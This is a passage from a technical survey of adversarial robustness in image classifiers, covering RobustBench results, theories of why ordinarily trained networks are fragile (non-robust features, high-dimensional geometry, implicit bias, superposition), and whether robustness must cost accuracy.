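| FARE | 48.79% | 14.00% | 79.37% | 31.07% |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes almost no difference to robust accuracy, so the gain comes from the altered images rather than the extra training. TeCoA matches the embeddings of altered images to the sentences for their true classes, and PMG-AFT adds a constraint on the image features. FARE trains the encoder without labels to give an altered image nearly the same embedding as the original, which is close to training for R directly. It loses the least accuracy of the three.

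Some robustness carries over to photographs from outside ImageNet. Oxford Pets is an easy case because ImageNet includes many dog breeds. On Stanford Cars, PMG-AFT was the best of the three but kept only 11.65%, compared with 0.02% for the original.

Even so, a radius of 1/255 is an eighth of the radius used on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and the scores depend on the list of classes as well as the encoder. Dong and colleagues tested these three methods with broader labels, such as "equine" in place of "horse" and "zebra". The attacks used during fine-tuning had aimed only at the narrow classes, and the encoders were much less robust to attacks aimed at the broad ones.

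### The highest scores

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was 44.04% among entries from 2018, 59.53% by 2019, 65.87% by 2020, 71.07% by 2023 and 73.71% by 2024. It rose about 22 points in the first two years and about 8 in the next four. As of April 2026, the table had no entries dated after 2024.

The leading network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a WideResNet-94-16 with an accuracy of 93.68%. It was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000. AutoAttack still finds an adversarial example for almost 2,000 of the 9,368 test images that the network labels correctly. The network's epsilon-robustness score is at most 80.03%.

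More data accounts for a good part of the progress. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, from 2020, has two entries that use the same design, WideResNet-70-16. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has an accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%. With extra images, both scores rose, to 91.10% and 65.87%. Among entries that list neither extra photographs nor synthetic images, the highest robust accuracy is 58.09%, only 14 points above Madry and colleagues' network.

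Networks score lower on harder tasks. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, also at 8/255, the leading network has an accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%. It comes from the 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, whose CIFAR-10 network of the same design scores 93.25% and 70.69%. The share of correct answers that survive falls from 76% with 10 classes to 57% with 100.

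On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 27.6% for an adversarially trained network from 2019 whose ordinary accuracy was 63.4%. That is modest, but the robust accuracy of undefended networks is close to zero at this radius.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

On RobustBench's ℓ2 table, the ordinarily trained network has an accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at a radius of 0.5. An adversarially trained network from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* has an accuracy of 94.74%, only four fewer correct answers in 10,000, but its robust accuracy at the same radius is 80.53%.

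No pair in the ℓ∞ table is quite as close to the ordinary network's accuracy, but at slightly lower accuracies the table has networks that are nearly equally accurate and span almost every level of robustness.

| Network (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | R is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Network | 93.79% | 0.26% | 6.47% |
| *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics* | 93.69% | 63.89% | 70.20% |
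| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 80.03% |
| *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* | 91.73% | 57.58% | 65.85% |
| *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* | 91.58% | 65.79% | 74.21% |
| *Sensible adversarial learning* | 91.51% | 34.22% | 42.71% |
| ClusTR | 91.03% | 0.00% | 8.97% |

The first three networks differ by 11 correct answers in 10,000, and the most accurate of them is the least robust.

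The differences come from how people trained the networks and how much data they used, not from the networks' design. ClusTR, the ordinarily trained network and the second network in the table are all WideResNet-28-10s. So is a network from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, which has an accuracy of 92.16% and a robust accuracy of 67.73%.

Networks with similar robust accuracy can likewise differ widely in accuracy. The five-layer network with certificates from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* has a robust accuracy of 32.64%, close to the 34.22% of the network from *Sensible adversarial learning*. Its accuracy is 44.73%, less than half the other network's, but 73% of its correct answers survive the attack, compared with 37% for the more accurate network.

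## Why does ordinary training give accuracy without robustness?

Suppose that an input consists of 10,000 numbers, called features, and that its true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1. The sign of a single feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, but a classifier that takes the sign of the average of all 10,000 is almost always right. The average still has mean 0.03y, while its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. It has the wrong sign only if it misses its mean by three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so the accuracy is

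Φ(0.03/0.01) = Φ(3) = 99.87%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

Subtracting 0.06y from every feature shifts each one by 0.06 against the label. The mean of the average becomes 0.03y − 0.06y = −0.03y and its standard deviation stays at 0.01, so the accuracy falls to Φ(−3) = 0.13%. Each shift is only 6% of a feature's standard deviation, so no single feature looks unusual afterwards.

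Suppose instead that a separate coin flip for each feature decides whether to add or subtract 0.06. The average of these shifts has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.06/100 = 0.0006. Variances of independent quantities add, so the average of the altered features has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.0006²) = 0.010018. The accuracy is Φ(0.03/0.010018) = Φ(2.995), or about 99.86%.

The results differ so much because of how the shifts affect the sum of the features, which has mean 300y and standard deviation 100. Shifts that all point the same way change the sum by 10,000 × 0.06 = 600, but random shifts mostly cancel and typically change it by only √10,000 × 0.06 = 6.

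The shift against the label is the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.06, because no other change moves the average further. Local constancy therefore holds only for inputs whose average is more than 0.06 from zero. These make up 0.13% of inputs, and the classifier labels nearly all of them correctly. So its epsilon-robustness score and its robust accuracy are both 0.13%, although its accuracy is 99.87%.

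Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that networks have adversarial examples largely because they are close to linear, which lets small changes add up in this way. The suggestion explains how a tiny change can have a large effect, but it is incomplete. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that some adversarial examples lie where the network is not locally linear, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Near-linearity also doesn't explain why training would produce a network that depends on so many weak features.

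### Why random noise misses the problem

A typical input with label +1 has an average of 0.03. For random shifts of ±0.06 to change its label, more than 7,500 of the 10,000 shifts would have to point against the label. The probability of that is below 1 in 10^500, so a tester could try a billion noisy copies and conclude that the input was perfectly stable. The input scores almost exactly 1 on the milder measure that Tibo and colleagues allow, which is the probability that a random change keeps the label, but it fails under local constancy.

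Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, compare random noise with deliberate changes for any linear classifier. They divide the size of noise that changes the label with some fixed small probability by the size of the smallest change that does so. For noise spread uniformly over an ℓ∞ ball, this ratio is, up to constants, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the list of weights, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖w‖₂ is their ℓ2 norm. For a classifier that averages 10,000 features, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 100. For a classifier that uses only one feature, it is 1, and random noise does about as much damage as a deliberate change of the same size.

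When there are d inputs and the weights point in a random direction, the ratio grows like √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to networks whose decision boundary is almost flat near the input.

Real networks show a less extreme version of the same pattern. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The median accuracy on test images was 95.80%, but a gradient-based attack fooled the networks on 89.96% of test images. For each image where the attack succeeded, the researchers then tried 2,000 random changes, limited in size to a multiple of the attack's change, as measured by the ℓ2 norm. At least one random change fooled the network on 0.17% of these images when the limit was twice the size of the attack's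 change, 2.57% when it was five times, and 40.57% when it was ten times. For a standard ImageNet network, whose inputs have 150,528 colour values, random changes up to ten times the size of the attack's change succeeded on only 2.5% of images.

These figures are low, but they would be much lower if the boundary were perfectly flat. In that case, trying 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the attack's change, should produce a success for fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in 10,000. Either the boundary bends towards many of the images or the attack's changes were longer than necessary. The second explanation is likely, because the attack searched for the smallest change in only one direction per image.

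Training with random noise is also a poor remedy. When Sutton and colleagues added large random changes to the training images, accuracy dropped a lot and the networks remained about as easy to attack. Tests with random noise generally miss this weakness, but they can detect it when typical inputs lie almost on the boundary, because random changes then cross it often. The dangerous case is a margin too wide for random noise to cross often but narrow enough for an attack to cross.

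### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues hold that networks are fragile because fragile patterns help them to classify correctly. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an opponent picks the worst allowed change δ for each input:

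E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. The average of the 10,000 features is an example. After rescaling, it scores 0.95 out of a possible 1 in the first formula, and −0.95 in the second at a radius of 0.06. Ordinary training does not penalize the use of such a feature, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the labels of unaltered inputs.

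To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features pointed to the labels:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and run 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to that class.
3. Relabel the altered image with the target class.
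4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on ordinary test images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like CIFAR-10 with the wrong labels. Each image's target class was either chosen at random or set by a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one on the list. Another version of the experiment used a simplified ImageNet with nine broad classes and a radius of 3.

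| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the changes were meaningless noise that happened to fool one network, the new CIFAR-10 network should have been about 10% accurate, the same as guessing. The result also counts against the idea that adversarial examples come from overfitting. An overfitted network has learned accidents of its particular training set, but the patterns learned here carry over to new images.

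The last row of the table is the stronger evidence. With random target classes, a little information about the true class may leak through the visible content, since PGD can also strengthen robust features slightly. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a published reply and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. With the fixed rule, learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test set. If the rule relabeled every cat as "deer", a network that learned what cats look like to people would call a test cat a deer. On CIFAR-10, 43.7% of the new network's answers matched the true labels, and only 16.2% matched the shifted ones.

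Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in steps 1 and 2. Small changes rarely altered that network's answers, so the changes added few fragile patterns for the target class. The new network then learned the visible content, so 65.5% of its answers matched the shifted labels and 5.8% matched the true ones.

Their other main experiment removes fragile features instead. For each training image x, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as x in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered image x's label. The new images should therefore contain the features that a robust network uses and little else that predicts the label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network's features. They measured robust accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 0.25 and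 0.5.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, 0.25 | Robust accuracy, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network's features | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network's features | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data lack fragile features. Weak attacks have inflated many reported scores, but here up to 2,500 steps of PGD lowered the accuracy by no more than two points. The gap between 48% and 82% is harder to interpret because part of it comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. In a version of the experiment that started from random noise, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt training images, 62.49% on rebuilt test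 images and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

In the best-known reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. These examples didn't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. So some adversarial examples are defects of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

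A recent privacy experiment indirectly supports their account. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) reversed adversarial training, rewarding a face-recognition network for relying on non-robust features. The network became easier to fool with adversarial examples but stayed more accurate than networks with competing privacy defences. The success rate of a standard attack that reconstructs recognisable faces from the network also fell, from 84% to 6.5%. We would expect this if the network had learned patterns that identify people but don't look like faces. However, Torp and colleagues infer the use of such patterns from the network's vulnerability, so the experiment can't rule out other causes of that vulnerability.

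### Small error rates and short distances

Geometric explanations don't depend on which features a network uses. In high dimensions, a set that contains only a tiny share of the data can still be close to nearly all of it, and a classifier's errors may form such a set.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, study a task whose geometry is known exactly. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere an input is on.

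Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, and all its errors lie in a cap around one pole. In n dimensions, a random point's height along the axis through that pole is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The cap therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(0.99)/√n, which is 2.33/22.4 = 0.104 for n = 500. A typical point has a height near zero, so it is only about 0.104 from the cap, although two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart.

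Spreading the errors out differently doesn't help. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about sets and their surroundings, implies that a cap is the arrangement that keeps errors furthest from the average point. Any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere therefore has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

The distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. Doubling it from 0.104 requires the error rate to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

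Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million test points. But PGD, restricted to the sphere so that the true label could not change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere was 1.25 apart. The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs and measured them repeatedly during training. Wherever they could estimate the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. On this task, making the networks much more robust would therefore have required lowering their error rate.

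The 10,000 features behave similarly, because normal distributions also obey an isoperimetric inequality. If any classifier mislabels 0.13% of the inputs with label +1, at least half of those inputs are within an ℓ2 distance of 3 of an error. By comparison, two random inputs with the same label are about 141 apart. The average of the features is a useful non-robust feature, and the classifier that uses it reaches this limit exactly. Its fragility in the ℓ2 norm is not a sign of bad training, because the geometry prevents any equally accurate classifier from doing much better.

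This argument assumes that the data fill a sphere or follow a similarly spread-out distribution, that the error rate is above zero, and that the ℓ2 norm is the right measure of distance. Nobody knows the distribution of natural images well enough to check the first assumption directly, but the robustness scores of real networks suggest that it doesn't hold strongly enough to explain why ordinary networks fail. The limit depends on the error rate and the data, not on how the classifier was trained. Yet the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has no robust accuracy in the ℓ2 norm, while an adversarially trained one with almost the same accuracy keeps most of its correct answers. Ilyas and colleagues also object that reasonably robust classifiers exist for standard image sets. Geometry may still limit how robust a network can be, but the ordinarily trained one is far below any such limit.

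Franceschi and colleagues' ratio leads to another geometric argument. If noise of a certain length makes a network mislabel a small share of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the image to the boundary should be roughly that length divided by √d. The argument assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around each image, but it assumes nothing about how the images are distributed. Plots of an ImageNet network's boundary along random directions do look nearly flat. But the argument starts from the network's response to noise, and Ilyas and colleagues object that it doesn't explain that response.

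### The solutions that gradient descent finds

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, tends to end at some of these settings rather than others, which is called its implicit bias. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) and *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) prove that this bias can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists.

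Both papers study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network labels all the training examples correctly, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so they never stop growing. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showed that the weights' relative sizes still converge. The limit satisfies the conditions for a minimum in the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping every training example's margin at 1 or more.

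Small weights do not guarantee that the boundary is far from the data. Take 100 training examples with 100 coordinates each. In example i, coordinate i is 10 and the others are 0. Fifty of the examples are positive and fifty are negative. One network that fits them has just two ReLUs:

s(x) = ReLU(sum of the "positive" coordinates / 10) − ReLU(sum of the "negative" coordinates / 10)

Every example gets the correct score, +1 or −1. But if we lower each of the fifty positive coordinates of a positive example by 0.1 and raise each of the fifty negative ones by 0.1, the two terms both equal 0.5. This change has an ℓ2 length of 1, a tenth of the example's length.

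A more robust network has a separate ReLU for each example, which switches on only when that example's coordinate exceeds 5. A change shorter than 5 can't switch off the right ReLU or switch on a wrong one, so the label stays the same. However, this network needs much larger weights. If we divide each network's weights between its layers to make their sum of squares as small as possible, that sum is about 204 for the robust network and 2.8 for the one with two ReLUs. A bias towards small weights therefore favours the fragile network.

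The fragile network has the same weakness as the average of 10,000 features, because many small changes add to the same sum. But here the classifier doesn't need the sum, since each example has one large coordinate that would be enough on its own to classify it.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* proves that, on data that form clusters, the same bias both prevents harmful overfitting and produces non-robust networks. This directly explains how training can give accuracy without robustness, at least for this kind of network. The earlier paper, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proves a lack of robustness only around the training examples. It argues that robustness is harder to achieve on new data, so failure on the training data suggests failure on new data too.

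Gilmer and colleagues saw something similar with a simple network whose boundary on the sphere task is an ellipsoid. They started it at weights that gave no errors, adversarial or otherwise. Further training lowered the average loss but greatly raised the worst-case loss, and after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared. Yet when they trained the same kind of network from scratch with unlimited examples, it reached a perfect solution, so the bias can apparently depend on the amount of data.

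The proofs cover only two-layer networks, so we don't know whether the results carry over to deep image networks. The theorems describe data on which gradient descent finds a fragile network even though more robust ones exist, and CIFAR-10 may or may not be similar. Ordinary training on Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt images gave substantial robustness, which is consistent with the theorems because they don't cover all data.

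### Features that share neurons

The newest explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern of activity across the neurons, and letting the directions overlap. This method, called superposition, works well when most features are absent from any one input, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

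The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the layer's activity is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. With directions of length 1, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The second term is what the other features add by accident. An attacker can make it large by changing many features slightly.

For example, suppose an input contains four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each measuring the evidence for one class. The true label is the class with the most evidence. A network with two neurons stores x₁ − x₃ on one and x₂ − x₄ on the other, and uses these values as the scores for classes 1 and 2. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so the network correctly answers "class 1". If each number changes by 0.03 to give (0.47, 0.43, 0.13, 0.07), class 1 still has the most evidence, but the scores become 0.34 and 0.36, so the network wrongly answers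 "class 2". Half of the change in the difference between the scores came from x₃ and x₄, which should not affect the comparison between classes 1 and 2.

With four neurons, each number could have its own neuron, and the answer would change only when the evidence for class 2 exceeded the evidence for class 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, introduced the idea that superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial attack, after measuring the effect in small artificial networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper's claim about how much this explains in practice is tentative, since other good theories of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

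Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs, like x₁ and x₃ in the example, so the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. Adversarial training decreased superposition, reducing the number of features per dimension and roughly halving the average interference.

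In a real network, a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because there is no known way to adjust superposition directly. They also couldn't measure it directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but one follows from Ilyas and colleagues' account. If robust networks ignore fragile features, their layers hold fewer features, so an autoencoder has less to reconstruct, however much the remaining features' directions overlap.

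Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in the autoencoder. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, and images altered by PGD activated 351. That fits an attack that slightly changes many features at once. But images altered by a single gradient step activated only 128, so an attack doesn't need to activate many more features in that stage.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the account in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025; ICML 2026). Their artificial task resembles the four-class example, and the label is the class with the most evidence. For a linear network with input weights Wₑ and class directions w, the change that most helps class k against class j is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). The changes that PGD found closely matched this formula. Their cosine similarity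 to the predicted changes (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack only if the true label stayed the same, so this result concerns the error-region definition. Such a network still scores below 100% on epsilon-robustness, because for inputs close to a tie between classes its answer changes within the ball, even though the new answer is correct.

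For real images, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. They then tested whether an attack from one class to another also changed the scores of the remaining classes in the pattern the overlaps predict. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions, 0.59 with 5 and 0.16 with 10.

The high correlations don't show that overlap made the images easy to attack. The scores are linear functions of the narrow layer, so if that layer has only two dimensions, any attack that moves an image from "truck" to "car" has to move the other eight scores roughly according to the overlaps. The correlations confirm only that attacks have these expected side effects. The correlation also falls to 0.16 in the network with 10 dimensions, which had the highest accuracy, 89.3%, and still had adversarial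 examples at a radius of 2/255. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Networks without a narrow layer can behave as if they had one. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, which is commonly used to prevent overfitting, may therefore increase interference.

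### Telling the accounts apart

Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, and the accounts explain this differently. If fragile features belong to the data, any two networks trained on similar data should learn some of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The designs that learned best from those images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples transferred from the ResNet-50. If superposition is responsible, attacks should transfer only between networks that arrange their features alike. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, networks trained on unrelated features arranged them differently each time, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks to use the same arrangement.

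Fragile features in the data do not easily explain the 5% result. All the networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, and a network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples. The fragility came from how each network stored its features. On photographs, the two explanations are much harder to tell apart, because networks trained on the same photographs probably share both their features and the way they store them.

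The relabelled images rule out the view that adversarial changes are meaningless, but they don't settle the question, because Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition predicts the same result. On their view, an attack adds small amounts of many useful features that interfere with the target class, and a new network can learn from those features.

Changing the size of a layer while keeping the data fixed would be a better test. If superposition causes the fragility, a network with larger layers should be more robust, whereas fragile features in the data would remain just as useful to it. The ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 640 numbers in its last internal layer and only ten classes to separate, so the classes don't need to overlap there, yet it has no robust accuracy. This is evidence against overlap between classes as the general cause, but not against overlap between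 the many smaller features in earlier layers, where nobody has a list of the features to check.

One way to test whether the implicit bias of gradient descent is responsible is to keep the data and the network fixed and change only the training. Adversarial training does this and produces much more robust networks, so the same network can have more robust weights than ordinary training finds. But adversarial training also discourages the use of fragile features and, in the toy networks, reduces superposition, so its success is consistent with all three explanations.

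These explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the problem. The data may contain thousands of weak patterns that predict the label. Gradient descent may tend to add them up, since that fits the training set with small weights. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, may let an attacker influence these patterns through unrelated features. High-dimensional geometry makes the resulting sum easy to shift, though random noise rarely reveals this weakness. Only the strongest versions of the explanations conflict. For example, superposition and fragile features in the data can't both be the main cause.

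The accounts also differ on whether making a network robust must lower its accuracy. If there are robust networks that are just as accurate and gradient descent doesn't find them, better training could in principle do so. But if fragile features carry information about the label that nothing else in the image carries, a network that doesn't use them will make more mistakes.

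## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Training a network to be robust usually lowers its accuracy. Perhaps no classifier is both highly accurate and highly robust. Or perhaps one exists, but the available training data aren't enough to find it, or current training methods fail to find it even though the data are sufficient. The loss is unavoidable only if no such classifier exists, and evidence about current methods or limited data can't establish that.

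### An example with a proven conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier scores well on both accuracy and robustness. One version of the task adds a strong feature to the 10,000 weak features from the earlier example. Each weak feature has mean 0.03y and variance 1, where y is the label. The strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise.

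Averaging the weak features still gives 99.87% accuracy, and shifting each of them by 0.06 still ruins that accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate. That feature is always +1 or −1, so no change smaller than 1 can flip its sign. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore also 95%, and its epsilon-robustness score is 100%.

The theorem says that any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

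δ · p/(1 − p)

if ε is at least twice the mean of the weak features, which here is 0.06. With p = 0.95 the limits are:

| Accuracy at least | Robust accuracy at most |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The derivation of the 19% starts with the 5% of inputs whose strong feature has the wrong sign. Only the weak features of these inputs point to the true label. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must classify at least 80% of the inputs in that 5% according to their weak features.

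Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. In 95% of inputs, the strong feature still points to the true label while the weak ones point to the false one. These altered inputs look just like conflicting inputs from the other class. The classifier again sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time, but now that is a mistake. At most 20% of the 95% survive, which is 19% of all inputs. (The classifier could instead make its permitted mistakes on inputs whose features all agree, but that would save fewer attacked inputs.)

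Tsipras and colleagues also prove how training affects a type of linear classifier in this example, if the weak features are slightly stronger. Minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the worst-case loss gives p for both. Adversarial training therefore loses about five points of accuracy, and neither more data nor a better method could avoid that loss without giving up robustness.

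The conflict depends on the 5% of inputs whose label shows only in the fragile features. If p were 1, a classifier using only the strong feature would score 100% on everything. To know whether photographs pose the same conflict, we would need to know how many have a label that only fragile patterns reveal. Tsipras and colleagues note that networks beat people on some benchmarks, and suggest this may be because networks use brittle features that people ignore. If they are right, a network that ignores those features would lose that advantage.

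The conflict also depends on an attack large enough to make the weak features look like the other class. A change of 0.06 is small for each feature, but a typical altered input is over three million times as likely to come from the other class as from its own, even with the strong feature still correct, so a classifier that changes its answer is following the evidence. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues on similar grounds that the altered inputs aren't proper adversarial examples under its definition, but allows that other definitions may lead to different conclusions. Photographs altered at 8/255 differ from this example because people can still see what they show.

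### When classes overlap

Sometimes even identical inputs can have different labels. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which always picks the most likely label:

Bayes error = average over inputs x of [ 1 − max over labels k of P(y = k | x) ]

Suppose inputs are single numbers with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, centred on +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The best classifier takes the sign of the input and has an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84.1%, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. At ε = 0.5, a correct answer survives only if the input is more than 0.5 from zero, so robust accuracy is Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. No other classifier has a higher robust accuracy at this radius. The overlap between the classes limits both scores, but there is no trade-off because the same classifier is best on both. In the example with the strong feature, the most accurate classifier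 and the most robust one are different.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* tries to calculate such limits for real data. It blurs the data by moving each input to a random point in its ball while keeping its label. If a classifier is correct on the whole ball, it is correct on the random point, so robust accuracy can't exceed the best accuracy on the blurred data. The paper proves that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial set of points in two overlapping crescents, blurring raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. On Chan, another artificial set, the error rises from 5.39% to 9.66%.

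The paper's best-known claim is much stronger. It is that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The calculation takes the best classifier for the blurred data and counts every input within ε of its boundary as lost, plus the errors elsewhere. But this describes only one classifier, and another may have a better-placed boundary. For instance, suppose the true label alternates between many stripes of width 1.5ε. Blurring leaves the best boundaries at the edges of the stripes, so every input is within 0.75ε of a boundary and the calculation gives a limit of about 0%. Yet a classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust accuracy of 50%.

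The figure also depends on the probability distribution of CIFAR-10 images, which nobody knows. The paper estimates it by placing a smooth bump of probability around each sample image, but because the images have 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap may come largely from the bumps. The paper separately estimates the Bayes error before blurring at between 3.1% and 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Yet *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of 0.5%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that human annotators disagree about some images, while the test set gives each image a single label.

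Attack results are also evidence against the 67.49% limit. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the limit's radius of 2/255. If 67.49% were a true limit, more than 600 of the test images that survived AutoAttack would have adversarial examples within 2/255 that it missed. That is possible, since attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, but it seems unlikely for a network of this kind.

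### When classes are far apart

Yang and colleagues argue that image classes don't overlap at the usual radii. They start from a theorem that if every pair of inputs with different labels is more than 2r apart, some classifier has both 100% accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at radius r.

The proof constructs the classifier by giving each point the label of the nearest possible input. If x is a truck and x′ is within r of x, then x′ is at most r from the nearest truck. Every other class is more than 2r from x, so it is more than r from x′. The classifier therefore still labels x′ "truck".

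Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image sets, using the ℓ∞ norm. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. The fourth column gives the largest radius at which the theorem applies to the training images. This radius is half the distance in the second column.
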